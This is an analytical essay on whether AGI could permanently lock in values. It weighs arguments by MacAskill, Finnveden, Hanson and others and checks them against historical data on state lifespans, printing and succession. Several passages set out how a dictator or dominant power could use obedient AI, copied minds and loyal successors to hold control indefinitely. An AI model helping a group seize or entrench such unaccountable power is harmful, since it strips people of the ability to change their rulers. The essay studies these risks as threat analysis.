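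This kind of control allows some change. A government could make revolution impossible and still let people vote to change its policies. An institution's commitments might also conflict. If it had promised to keep power, obey its people and leave their beliefs alone, it would have to break one of those promises once the people wanted it gone.

Finnveden and colleagues find the arguments about storing values and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure that AI would pursue the values faithfully forever. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by stagnating completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

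### Persistence without a world government

MacAskill adds several mechanisms that could work within one country or across many. The simplest is immortality. If medicine stopped ageing, or people could live on as emulations, today's leaders might still hold power in the distant future. He imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies.

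Immortality keeps a person in office, but that person's beliefs can still change. Self-modification could prevent this. A religious zealot might edit her mind so that no evidence could shake her faith, and members of a political movement might do the same to prove their loyalty. Less drastic changes could also last. A person who gives herself a desire to obey a teacher, and a desire to keep that desire, is unlikely to reverse the change later.

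Values could also outlive the people who hold them. Parents have never been able to choose their children's values precisely, which is one reason each generation differs from the last. Most new minds after AGI will probably be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and people may eventually be able to do the same for their biological children. A dictator could then create subjects who sincerely supported the regime and would not need to be watched. A free society could also preserve its current moral views by accident if everyone designed successors who shared them.

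Rival countries could make a binding treaty by giving all their military and police AIs the goal of upholding it. Each side would have to verify that the other's AIs had that goal. Advances in reading AI systems' internal computations might make this verification possible.

Rulers would not need all these tools from the start. MacAskill calls the gradual version "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a government has a 95% chance of surviving its first 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If the risk of losing power halves in each successive period, the chance of surviving all of them is

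0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.90.

If the risk instead stays at 5% per period, the chance of surviving 20 periods, or about ten million years, is 36%, and it eventually falls to zero. In general, if *h*(*t*) is the risk per year at time *t*, the chance of surviving until time *T* is

e^(−∫₀^*T* *h*(*t*) d*t*).

For that chance to stay above zero forever, *h*(*t*) must fall faster than 1/*t*.

Continuing invention would make it very hard for a government to last a million years. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance every century that somebody invented a weapon capable of overthrowing it, its chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 22,000, even if it had eliminated every other danger. Technological maturity would remove this risk.

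### Defence-dominance between stars

Lock-in might not need a single ruler if rival powers could never conquer one another. Territory is defence-dominant when holding it is much easier than taking it. Nuclear missiles can help make territory defence-dominant, even though they are purely destructive, because few governments would invade a country that could retaliate with them.

Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes MacAskill's essay, gives several reasons why defenders may have the advantage in wars between star systems. An attacker would have to move its forces over many light-years, probably in full view. The defender could surround its system with dust, and a spacecraft's collision with a one-gram grain at 90% of the speed of light would release about as much energy as two Hiroshima bombs. As a last resort, the defender could threaten to destroy everything the attacker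 hoped to gain.

Distance also makes it hard to aim. An attacker four light-years away would see a target as it was four years ago, and a laser beam would take another four years to arrive. If the target had unpredictably changed its speed by one kilometre a second, it could be anywhere within 250 million kilometres of its expected position, which is more than the distance from the Sun to Mars. In a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away, a target that made the same change could be about 17 light-years from its expected position. In a video about intergalactic war, the presenter Robert Wiblin argues that known physics strongly favours defenders at such distances, so civilisations will probably keep whichever galaxies they colonise first.

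But some valuable targets can't dodge. Solar collectors have to stay near their star, and stars move predictably, so a cautious defender might have to give up the most efficient way of gathering energy. Missiles could also correct their aim as they approached, although the defender would only have to push them slightly off course. And an enemy that wanted only to destroy would not be deterred by the prospect of ruining what it attacked. Physicists do not know whether anyone could trigger vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. MacAskill thinks defenders of star systems would more likely than not have the advantage, but he isn't confident.

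If he is right, the first division of space could matter for as long as civilisation lasts. Under a first-come, first-served rule, whoever was strongest when settlement began would keep most of the resources. An auction would favour whoever was richest. Later owners could still trade star systems or give them away, but the outcome would depend heavily on the starting shares. MacAskill doesn't regard this as lock-in by itself, because ideas can spread between systems without territory changing hands.

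Technological maturity matters more for independent star systems than for a world government. A world government could ban weapons research before anyone made dangerous inventions, but star systems could not easily impose such a ban on each other. Their inspectors would be years away, and if defence were dominant, they could not invade a neighbour that broke the rules. Any of them might therefore find a way to break the others' defences, as attackers eventually did with castles. The balance can be permanent only if no such invention is possible, or if defenders still have the advantage once everyone has it.

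At technological maturity, the balance between attack and defence would stop changing, whichever side it favoured. If the best possible weapons favoured attackers, a galaxy of rival powers would still be unstable. The powers might keep conquering each other until one ruled the whole galaxy.

### Hanson's response to MacAskill

Hanson doubts much of this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that MacAskill mixes up two processes. In one, a power with fixed values takes over the world and imposes them. In the other, competition gradually selects the values that spread best, without anyone taking over.

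Hanson argues that immortality is not enough for the first process. Until recently, biologists thought bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete constantly and none has taken over. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software can in principle last forever, but Hanson says it "consistently rots". He thinks only one of MacAskill's takeover scenarios might produce such dominance. In that scenario, a single AI very quickly becomes far more capable than everyone else, and Hanson has long been sceptical of that.

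Finnveden and colleagues' argument rests on more than immortality. Firms change partly because their staff leave, and unlike an institution run by AI, they can't restore their founders to check whether they have drifted. Software stops working over time mainly because the machines and programs around it change while its code stays the same. Those machines and programs would change less after technological maturity, although new laws, customs and rivals could still cause trouble.

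Hanson's doubts about a takeover are harder to answer. Finnveden and colleagues show how a dominant institution might keep its position, but they mostly assume that it is already dominant. They and MacAskill suggest another route, in which major powers agree to create such an institution or bind themselves by treaty. That would require an unusual degree of cooperation, but not a sudden leap by one AI.

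Hanson also thinks MacAskill's proposals are dangerous. MacAskill wants humanity to reflect at length on its values before making irreversible choices, with rules to stop any one country or culture from dominating in the meantime. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to enforce this could lock in its own values. He expects values to converge much faster under such an authority than under open competition. So he accepts that lock-in could happen, although he is sceptical that AGI will let one power seize the world.

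### Competition and reflection

Competition could undermine lock-in by rewarding some values over others. Suppose one society reinvests everything and grows by 2% a year, while another spends a little on its citizens' comfort and grows by 1.8%. If they start at the same size, the first will be seven times as large after 1,000 years. Societies that cared most about expansion might eventually control nearly everything, whatever values were common at the start.

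Finnveden and colleagues expect values to matter less for success once AGI exists. Human subjects may need to believe in a king's divine right before they will fight for him, but an AI could share his goal and pursue it competently. Any AI that wants to achieve something in the distant future also has a reason to gather resources now, whatever it plans to do with them. This does not fully answer the example, because the second society's values require it to spend resources as it goes. Physical limits would help the second society more, because once neither society can grow, the first stops gaining on the second, which can keep what it has if defenders have the advantage.

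Moral reflection might also lead societies with very different values to the same conclusions, if there are moral truths that any careful thinker would eventually find. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their claim about preserving many different values would then be false for any institution willing to pursue philosophy wherever it led. The claim would still apply to institutions that refused, which they hope would be rare. MacAskill points out that a dictator would face little pressure to justify her views or even hear opposing ones. People who had already edited their own beliefs might not converge either.

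Brian Tomasik, in Reducing Suffering's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, is unsure how likely a superintelligent civilisation is to preserve its goals. Even if it does, he thinks its values may first drift far from ours. In that case lock-in would still occur, but today's leaders might have little influence over which values lasted.

### Alien civilisations

Hanson's last objection is that a power ruling everything that came from Earth would still have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the main exception to their argument, because an alien civilisation could be stronger than ours when they first met. They cite models in which humanity probably won't see another civilisation for billions of years, even on assumptions favourable to alien life. The outcome of a meeting would depend on whether attackers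 or defenders had the advantage.

The objection limits how long lock-in could last but does not show that it is impossible. Finnveden and colleagues count values as locked in if they persist for millions of years and greatly affect how good the future is, and a billion years is easily long enough. The danger of meeting outsiders could also eventually end. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies permanently out of reach, so an institution that controlled its whole group of galaxies by then would never meet an outsider again.

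## What history shows about why regimes and values change

The case for lock-in at technological maturity depends on the claim that new technology has been an important cause of political and moral change. History partly supports this. Farming, printing and firearms seem to have changed what people believed or who held power. But states also fell every few centuries even when technology was hardly changing, so slow invention alone has not been enough to keep governments in power.

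### Technologies that changed values

Farming may have had the largest effect on regimes and values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it led people to live close together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchical government. They also suggest that people who had valued equality probably came to accept hierarchy as a result. According to Noema's *Humanity's Endgame*, hunter-gatherer societies prevailed for the first 300,000 years of our species, before centralised states came to dwarf them. The basic form of society may therefore have lasted longest when technology changed least. But hunter-gatherers left no written record of their values, which could have changed many times.

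The political effects of farming also took a long time to appear. The earliest states in Kemp's (2024) *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* are Egypt's first dynasties, from 3100 BC. Hanson dates the dominance of farming to almost two thousand years earlier. If an invention can take that long to reshape politics, values could keep changing for millennia after the last invention.

Johannes Gutenberg built Europe's first movable-type press in Mainz around 1450, and the price of books fell by about 85% after presses spread. Martin Luther began his protest against the Catholic Church in 1517, and by 1520 his 30 publications had sold over 300,000 copies. Reformers also printed cheap pamphlets that people could read aloud to those who couldn't read.

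The press's own effect on religion is hard to measure because printers preferred large cities, which differed from small ones in many other ways. In the raw data, cities with a press were if anything less likely to become Protestant. In *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2014) adjusted for differences such as population, political independence and the presence of a university or bishop. He also used each city's distance from Mainz as an instrument, which is something that affects a city's religion only by affecting whether it had a press. Comparing cities by distance should separate the effect of the press from that of, say, an unusually literate population.

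Rubin found that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. An earlier version of the study (Rubin 2011) estimated the effect at 52 points in 1530, 44 in 1560 and 29 in 1600. He suggests that early presses helped the movement start, while politics and the wider spread of printing mattered more later. *A time to print, a time to reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini) also finds that the press helped Protestantism spread. It traces the press partly to an earlier technology, the mechanical clock, since towns with one were 34–40 points more likely to have a press by 1500.

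The figures depend on using distance from Mainz as an instrument for access to printing, which may not be valid. Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, points out that presses had reached more than 120 cities by 1480, so there is little reason to think distance from Mainz still determined who could get one in 1500. Zhao also tested a similar instrument, distance from Luther's town of Wittenberg, by replacing it with distance from each of 25 other places. Distance from 24 of them also predicted which cities became Protestant. Being close to Rome appeared to make a city more likely to leave the Catholic Church, and this effect was more than three times as strong as the effect of being close to Wittenberg.

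The likely explanation is that neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so distance from almost anywhere will predict something. In Zhao's simulations, distance from a chosen point had no effect, but a standard test detected one 94% of the time.

This makes Rubin's percentages doubtful, but printing may still have been important. Zhao cites an estimate that printers produced some ten million copies of pamphlets between 1518 and 1530. When printers both near Wittenberg and more than 400 kilometres away published the same pamphlet by Luther, the distant editions appeared only about a month later on average. If pamphlets travelled that fast, people in cities without a press could read them too, and comparing cities with and without presses could miss much of printing's effect on Europe as a whole.

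Firearms in Japan are a more ambiguous case. Finnveden and colleagues cite Jared Diamond's account of how Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government had a reason to rearm, presumably because it feared war with well-equipped outsiders. Guns were already an old invention by then, and Japan had been able to do without them because no rival forced it to keep up. A state without rivals might therefore block a dangerous technology long before technological maturity.

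### States that fell while technology stood almost still

If new technology were the main cause of political change, states should have lasted a very long time when little new technology appeared. At Hanson's growth rate for the farming era, world output would have taken 220 years to grow by about 18%, which now takes roughly six years.

Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600 and found that they lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifespans fitted an exponential distribution, the pattern that results when the risk of collapse stays constant as an empire ages. That risk was about 0.46% a year.

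*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years and found the same pattern with a somewhat longer average. But *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that states became more fragile with age for about two centuries. It used survival analysis, a method for studying how the risk of death changes over a lifetime. *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Resilience, 2024) reports that the same rise in fragility appeared in a second database, of 291 societies.

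| Study | Sample | Average lifespan | Risk of ending as a state aged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman | 41 empires, 3000 BC to AD 600 | about 220 years | constant |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires, past five thousand years | 298 years (median 210) | constant |
| Scheffer and colleagues | 324 premodern states | about 200 years | rose for two centuries, then levelled off |

The studies disagree about young states, but none found that states became less likely to end as they aged. Premodern rulers therefore do not seem to have reached MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". If states last 298 years on average and their risk of ending stays constant, the chance of one lasting 10,000 years is about 3 in 10¹⁵.

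A few states lasted far longer than average. Ciliberti's formula predicts that about six of the 168 empires would last a thousand years, and at least five did. It predicts that only 0.2 would last two thousand years, but Elam in ancient Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India lasted about that long. These two may have been unusually stable, or historians may have grouped several states under one name. Kemp left Elam out of his dataset because either its dates or its status as a state was too uncertain.

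Data quality is a problem for all of these studies. Arbesman relied on lists that the political scientist Rein Taagepera published in the 1970s, and Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) warns that historians have since revised much of what they believed at the time. For example, they once thought that the Medes ruled from Anatolia to central Iran or even Afghanistan, but are now sure only that the Medes controlled part of the Zagros Mountains and could bully their neighbours.

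How we define the end of a state matters even more. Kemp's dataset, which Scheffer and colleagues used, can count a state as ending when one Chinese dynasty replaces another, or when Rome changes from a republic to an empire. These changes may leave most people's values untouched. Values can also change without a state ending, as when the Roman Empire adopted Christianity. CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, describes a stricter version of the dataset in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. According to a BBC article by Kemp, reposted by shekinahcancook in *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, the effect of age remains when dynasties are left out.

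The lifespans are therefore good evidence that rulers regularly lost power, but weaker evidence about how often values changed. How often values changed matters more for value lock-in, but nobody has comparable data on it.

### Collapse without new inventions

Most proposed causes of these collapses do not involve new technology. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. Ciliberti thinks large empires more often fell to rare outside shocks, such as a massive invasion or a major climate crisis. The two explanations are compatible because, as the archaeologist Tim Kohler argues in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), a drought may bring down a state only if it is already weak.

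Resilience describes one such sequence among the Pueblo societies, maize farmers in what is now the southwestern United States. They went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Each time, the population fell and violence rose, and each recovery was slower than the one before.

Neighbours could also conquer a state without any technological advantage. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of the Old World in which other states annexed about 70% of the states that fell. The other 30% collapsed from within, in crises that began when a growing elite ran out of opportunities. Very large states had fewer rivals capable of invading them but did not last correspondingly longer, because the largest all eventually collapsed from within. These results depend on the rules of the simulation, so they are weak evidence about real empires,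 but they suggest that a world government could fall even without foreign rivals.

Old inventions have sometimes decided wars when they reached a new place. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies overthrew it. The Spaniards' steel and guns were familiar in Europe but new to the Aztecs. Such cases support the view that differences in technology topple states, even when neither side has just invented anything.

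There is little good evidence that regimes fall faster now that technology changes quickly. *Quantifying the ‘end of history’ through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* estimates how likely countries are to move between degrees of democracy and autocracy, then simulates 100,000 regimes of each type. In the simulations, half of the full democracies became autocracies within 244 years, and half of the full autocracies became democracies within 69. The median for democracies is slightly longer than the median life of Ciliberti's empires, so the comparison gives no clear sign that regimes now fall faster. It can't rule this out either, because a country can become an autocracy without ceasing to exist, and a median of 244 years extrapolates well beyond the age of almost any democracy.

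### What happens when rulers die

Succession is another possible cause of change. Bryan Caplan, as reported by Finnveden and colleagues, argues that it was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's rule three years after Stalin died, and China began its market reforms two years after Mao died. Caplan thinks another cause was that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

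However, Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Many rulers lost power or died of other causes before old age could end their rule. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 Roman rulers, or 62%, were murdered, killed themselves or died in battle with a foreign enemy.

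Reigns in China followed a pattern similar to that of empires. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, studied emperors from 221 BC to 1911 and found that reigns ended at a constant rate, with half ending within ten years. An emperor who had ruled for 20 years was no more likely to lose the throne in the next year than one who had just gained it, even though he had aged 20 years.

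European data also suggest that longer lives don't always mean longer reigns. According to *Survival and longevity of European rulers*, which covers the period since 1354, rulers in western and northern Europe lived longer over time, but their reigns became shorter in the west and stayed about the same length in the north. One reason is that they came to the throne later. In a hereditary monarchy, if every king lives 20 years longer, each heir waits 20 years longer to succeed him. But if ageing stopped altogether, whoever held the throne at that point might never have to give it up.

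Caplan and Sandberg could both be right, because the effect of ageing depends on how secure the ruler is otherwise. Suppose a dictator has a 2% chance each year of losing power through old age and an 8% chance of losing it for other reasons. She rules for ten years on average, and ending ageing raises this to only 12.5. If the other risks total just 0.1% a year, ending ageing raises the average from 48 years to 1,000. Stalin and Mao both died in office, which suggests they were much closer to the second case than most dictators.

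Sandberg's estimate therefore applies to dictators who face the usual risk of coups, and it could be far too low for a ruler whose police and army could not turn against her. Likewise, a technology that removes one cause of change has little effect while the other causes are large, but it can have a large effect once they are small.

### Values and institutions that outlast states

Some beliefs have lasted much longer than any of the states that adopted them. Christianity is nearly two thousand years old, and Finnveden and colleagues note that the Bible's authors still influence the world because they could write. But Christians have disagreed about what the text requires. Luther and his Catholic opponents read the same Bible and came to different conclusions about salvation and the authority of the Church.

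Local religious loyalties have varied more. Zhao gives the example of Augsburg, where Lutherans outnumbered Catholics seven to three in 1645. The two groups were equal in number by the 1750s, and Lutherans became a minority soon afterwards. Austria once had many Protestants, but Emperor Rudolf II began suppressing their worship in 1578, and their numbers fell dramatically after 1620. Printing may have helped Protestantism spread there, but a determined government was still able to reverse the change.

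Economists have also looked for subtler effects that last for centuries. Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann argued in 2009 that Protestantism made parts of nineteenth-century Prussia more prosperous, largely because the reformers had wanted people to be able to read. Rubin cites other work linking the medieval independence of some Italian and German cities to greater social capital (the trust and cooperation that help people act together) and to better economic outcomes later. If these findings are right, a political or religious choice can still affect people's lives hundreds of years later.

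Many of these findings are fragile for the same reason as Rubin's. Becker and Woessmann used distance from Wittenberg as their instrument, and Zhao compares the problem with one that the economist Morgan Kelly identified in studies of persistence generally. Zhao also cites a 2021 study in which Becker and Woessmann's results disappeared once differences between districts were taken into account, and another study that attributes the gaps in prosperity to ethnicity rather than religion.

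Researchers also tend to study past events whose effects they suspect are still visible, and give less attention to those whose effects disappeared, so persistence may look more common than it is. Even a real effect on prosperity would fall far short of value lock-in. Protestantism could have made a region richer by teaching people to read, even if their descendants came to reject much of what the reformers believed.

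Constitutions can also last a long time, but the best-known example, the US Constitution, has not kept the country's values fixed. In an article quoted by the blog Afflictor, Arbesman observed that the United States, 223 years after ratifying its Constitution, had outlasted most of the empires in his data. Americans have amended it 27 times, including to abolish slavery and give women the vote. According to Washington State University, the climate scientist Tim Lenton draws a similar lesson from the longest-lived premodern societies, which survived crises but "had to reinvent themselves in the process."

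### Conditions that no past society has met

History is therefore strong evidence that slow technological change alone would not cause lock-in. It is much weaker evidence about a technologically mature society, which would differ from ancient Egypt in more than its rate of invention. Premodern rulers had none of the tools that AGI might provide, such as copied minds and soldiers who never desert.

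No government has ever ruled the whole world. Even the largest empires had neighbours, and their subjects could learn that people elsewhere lived differently. Finnveden and colleagues point out that world government has not been technically feasible for long, so its absence so far is weak evidence about whether it could exist in future. Its absence is also weak evidence about how long such a government would last. The simulated empires that collapsed from within are only a rough guide, because a world government run by AI might not have an elite competing for positions.

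The historical record is also too short to show whether stability for millions of years is possible. The 324 states in Scheffer and colleagues' sample lasted an average of 200 years each, or about 65,000 years in total. Even if no government had collapsed in 65,000 combined years, we could be 95% confident only that the annual risk of collapse was below about 1 in 20,000. At a risk of 1 in 20,000, a government would last about 20,000 years on average.

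## Whether a short window makes lock-in likely

We cannot tell from past states how stable a technologically mature society would be, so the link between a short window and lock-in rests on more general arguments. The best known concerns the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that "we live during the hinge of history". In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, MacAskill (2020) tried to make this claim precise and test it. He calls a time influential if people can expect to do a lot of good by spending a given amount of money or effort then, instead of investing it for later. If a hunter-gatherer could have changed the whole human future but had no way of knowing it, MacAskill would call that moment pivotal but not influential.

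### The argument from fast growth

The world economy cannot keep growing at its present rate for another 10,000 years, so MacAskill infers that the period of unusually fast growth must lie close to us. Anyone who gives at least a 10% chance that the most influential time comes during such growth should therefore give at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. That is far higher than the 1 in 100,000 chance for a 10,000-year period picked at random from a civilisation that lasts a billion years.

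The future may depend on how people handle a few critical technologies, such as AI or very dangerous weapons. If so, influential times are likely to be times of rapid technological progress, because a society that makes more inventions per year is more likely to reach a critical one in that year. Suppose three critical inventions are scattered at random among 1,000. A decade that produces 50 of the 1,000 has a 14% chance of producing at least one of the three. If the same 50 inventions took a thousand years, each decade's chance would be about 0.15%.

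MacAskill considers this the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential, but he points out that it doesn't favour this century over others in the next few thousand years. A 10% chance spread evenly over 100 centuries is 0.1% per century. He also thinks rapid change makes long-term projects harder, because nobody can predict the technology they will have to cope with. So a period of rapid change could settle the future while giving few people a real opportunity to steer it.

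The argument has another gap. Physics limits the total amount of growth, but growth could stop for 100,000 years and then resume, and the later period of fast growth might be the most influential.

### What Grilo's objection changes

In *Will the vast majority of technological progress happen in the longterm future?*, Grilo accepts that critical inventions are more likely when technology advances quickly. But he does not think it follows that the 10,000 years with fast growth are the most influential, because he expects people and AIs to keep inventing long after growth has ended.

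MacAskill's conclusion still follows if the most influential time comes during fast economic growth and such growth happens only once. Grilo's objection removes a reason to believe the first of these premises. The argument about critical inventions favours times of fast technological progress, while the limits on atoms and energy apply to economic growth. If progress can stay fast without growth, a critical invention could come at any time in the next million years.

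Suppose there is a 50% chance that some critical invention decides the future, and that it is as likely to come early as late in the order of remaining inventions. If the next 10,000 years contain 90% of those inventions, the chance that the decisive one arrives in that time is 45%, compared with 0.5% if they contain only 1%. MacAskill's argument therefore requires most remaining inventions to come within about ten thousand years, the broadest sense of a short window, but not within two decades.

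But critical inventions may not be scattered at random. AGI would provide most of the tools for lock-in, and it would arrive at the start of the surge whether the surge lasted ten years or a million. If AGI is the critical invention, the decisive moment could come soon even if Grilo is right about what happens afterward.

### Whether the present could be so unusual

In 2020 MacAskill himself doubted that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, a person picked at random has a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential. Even someone who started with a chance of 1 in 100 million would need evidence that multiplied the odds by about 10 million to reach 1 in 10. He notes that a barely statistically significant result from a well-run trial multiplies them by only about three. He thought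 informal arguments about AI could not be millions of times stronger than that.

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that this calculation assumes a vast future population, whereas Parfit thought humanity might not survive the next few centuries. The right starting probability is the average of 1/*N* over all possible values of *N*, the number of present and future people in millions. If there is a 10% chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last generation, that average is at least 0.1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, which is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure.

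Mogensen's correction makes it more plausible that we live at a time when extinction is a serious danger, but it raises the plausibility of lock-in by less. A civilisation with permanently fixed values could still have a trillion trillion members, in which case the starting probability would be as low as MacAskill said.

By 2025 MacAskill had moved away from his earlier scepticism. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that predictions based on how a particular process works had done better on COVID-19, solar power and AI than predictions based on broad historical trends. He had compared them only informally, and he acknowledged that superforecasters do not share many of his views. His stronger reason was that researchers could now measure how well AI does machine-learning research, which they could not do when he first formed his view. This is evidence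 that a surge may be near, but it does not test whether a surge would end in lock-in.

### Four possible futures

A short window could come with lock-in or without it, and so could a long one. Four invented histories show how.

People who link a short window to lock-in worry about a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2035 and, by 2050, people have made nearly every invention that could shift the balance of power. An alliance that was six months ahead of its rivals disarms them and uses military robots to enforce a constitution. After 2050, nobody can invent anything that would dislodge the alliance.

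The same inventions could arrive in the same 15 years without leading to lock-in. A dozen powers might keep pace with one another, each too strong for the others to conquer, and sign treaties that lapse every 30 years unless all sides renew them. Religions and ideologies could then rise and fall for the next million years, even if everyone used the same machines throughout.

Lock-in could also come early in a long window. Suppose important inventions keep arriving for 100,000 years, but a world government founded in 2100 owns every laboratory. Because it examines each discovery first, it can use a new weapon or build a defence against one before anyone else can, so new inventions strengthen the government instead of threatening it.

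In the last history, invention continues for just as long but nobody controls it. Every few thousand years, a new weapon or means of persuasion brings down the leading power. Values keep changing, much as they have since farming began.

Lock-in therefore does not require a short window. A dominant power could absorb later inventions, as in the third history, or forbid research. If a ban on research lasted, most of the progress that civilisation ever made would fall in the brief period before the ban, so the window would turn out to have been short. But lock-in would have caused the short window. Someone who looked only at civilisations' histories might find that short windows and lock-in usually go together and wrongly conclude that short windows cause lock-in.

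A short window is also not sufficient for lock-in, because rivalry might continue or people might choose to stay open to change. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests ways to postpone irreversible decisions: major treaties could require regular renewal, and governments could temporarily ban claims to resources in space. Even a global dictator might later give up power.

Society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which MacAskill calls the "lock-in paradox" in a passage quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. Under the uncertainty definition, a rule that protected free speech for a million years would count as locked in, even though people's values could still change. By the same definition, the second history contains lock-in if its powers are certain to keep renewing the treaties.

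### Lock-in escape velocity

Even a government with a weak hold on power could reach the "lock-in escape velocity" described in MacAskill's Forethought essay, at which each period of security lets it gain another twice as long. The earlier example was a government with a 5% risk of losing power in its first ten years. The table extends that example to governments that start out less secure.

| Risk in the first period | Chance of surviving 20 periods if the risk stays the same | Chance of surviving forever if the risk halves each period |
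|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 90% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 29% |

So even a government with a 50% chance of surviving its first decade might last forever. But its yearly risk would have to fall to a quarter of its previous level with each period, because each period is twice as long as the one before. A government that starts with a 5% risk over ten years would have to reduce it to about 1 in 50 million per year by its tenth period, which would begin after some 5,000 years. Premodern states did not reduce their yearly risk at all as they aged.

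The government's chance of lasting forever therefore depends on how long invention continues. In the earlier example, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance every century that somebody invents a weapon capable of overthrowing the government. This danger lowers the government's chance of lasting forever by about 0.1% if invention ends after a century, and by about 10% if it ends after 10,000 years.

This calculation assumes that the danger per year is fixed, so a shorter window means less total danger. But a surge might instead bring the same dangerous inventions in less time. If 20 such inventions remain and each has a 10% chance of bringing down the government, its chance of surviving all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, whether they arrive over a decade or a million years. In that case, the shortness of the surge would do little to protect the government in power when it began. The government in power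 at the end would benefit most, because it would face no more such inventions.

MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come before the technology for permanent control exists. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a dictator who can hold power for only 10 years but uses them to gain another 20. If AGI arrives during those 20 years, the dictator can use it to stay in power indefinitely. A temporary seizure of power shortly before a surge in technological progress could therefore matter far more than one in an ordinary century.

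MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States might turn out to have shaped the distant future. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years, and if their country builds the first superintelligence, it might create lasting institutions based on those values. Nobody in 1787 could have predicted this, so under the uncertainty definition, lock-in would come much later than the Constitution, once the outcome was in little doubt.

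### How speed affects decisions

The pace of a surge could also make lock-in more likely, even if many discoveries came later, because human thought and political institutions would not speed up as much as technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to living through the technological changes of 1925–2025 with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The Cuban missile crisis suggests that leaders might take more risks when they have less time to decide. President Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. If events had moved ten times as fast, the president would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that AI might deliver as much as 1,000 years of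 progress in a decade. At that pace, the 13-day crisis would have lasted about three hours.

AI advisers could make up for some of the lost time. MacAskill expects companies to rely on them quickly and governments to be slower, because of rules on purchasing and data privacy and because voters may not accept handing political power to machines. Trial and error would still work less well, since some mistakes take years to show up. Haste makes bad decisions more likely, but would-be dictators would be short of time too, and a bad decision leads to lock-in only if people can't reverse it or if somebody gains the means to prevent a reversal before the mistake becomes clear.

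Small leads could also become decisive. Suppose two rival countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If their AI's capabilities double every year, the leader's are 1.4 times its rival's. If they double every month, the leader's are 64 times its rival's. This is one reason MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest.

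The gap would close again once the leader reached technological maturity, because the other country would catch up six months later. A lead is therefore decisive only if the leader uses it before then, for instance to disarm its rival or seize resources it can hold afterwards. Spies could shorten the lead by stealing the leader's methods.

Rulers might also have stronger motives to secure their power. New technology could let small groups make biological weapons, and persuasive new ideologies could threaten the existing order. Widespread surveillance would help rulers deal with both those dangers and their opponents. Medicine that stopped ageing would add a selfish motive, because a leader who expected to live for thousands of years would have much more to gain from staying in office.

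History leaves little doubt that some people would try to lock in their values. Between 1209 and 1229, a crusade launched by Pope Innocent III killed about 200,000 Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Stalin's purges of 1936–38 killed around a million people. MacAskill adds that even people with good intentions might think it reckless to leave their values unprotected, since fascists might otherwise take over. These motives exist however fast technology advances, but a surge in progress would give rulers a new emergency to justify acting on them and better tools for doing so.

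### What a long window would change

If invention continued for a very long time, people would have more opportunities both to overturn a bad arrangement and to fall into a permanent one. Suppose a society that is open to change has a 0.1% chance each century of coming under a government that no later invention can dislodge. The chance of this happening is about 10% within 10,000 years and 99.995% within a million years. A long window would prevent lock-in only if the chance per century also fell towards zero, or if people could always use later inventions to overthrow whoever was in charge.

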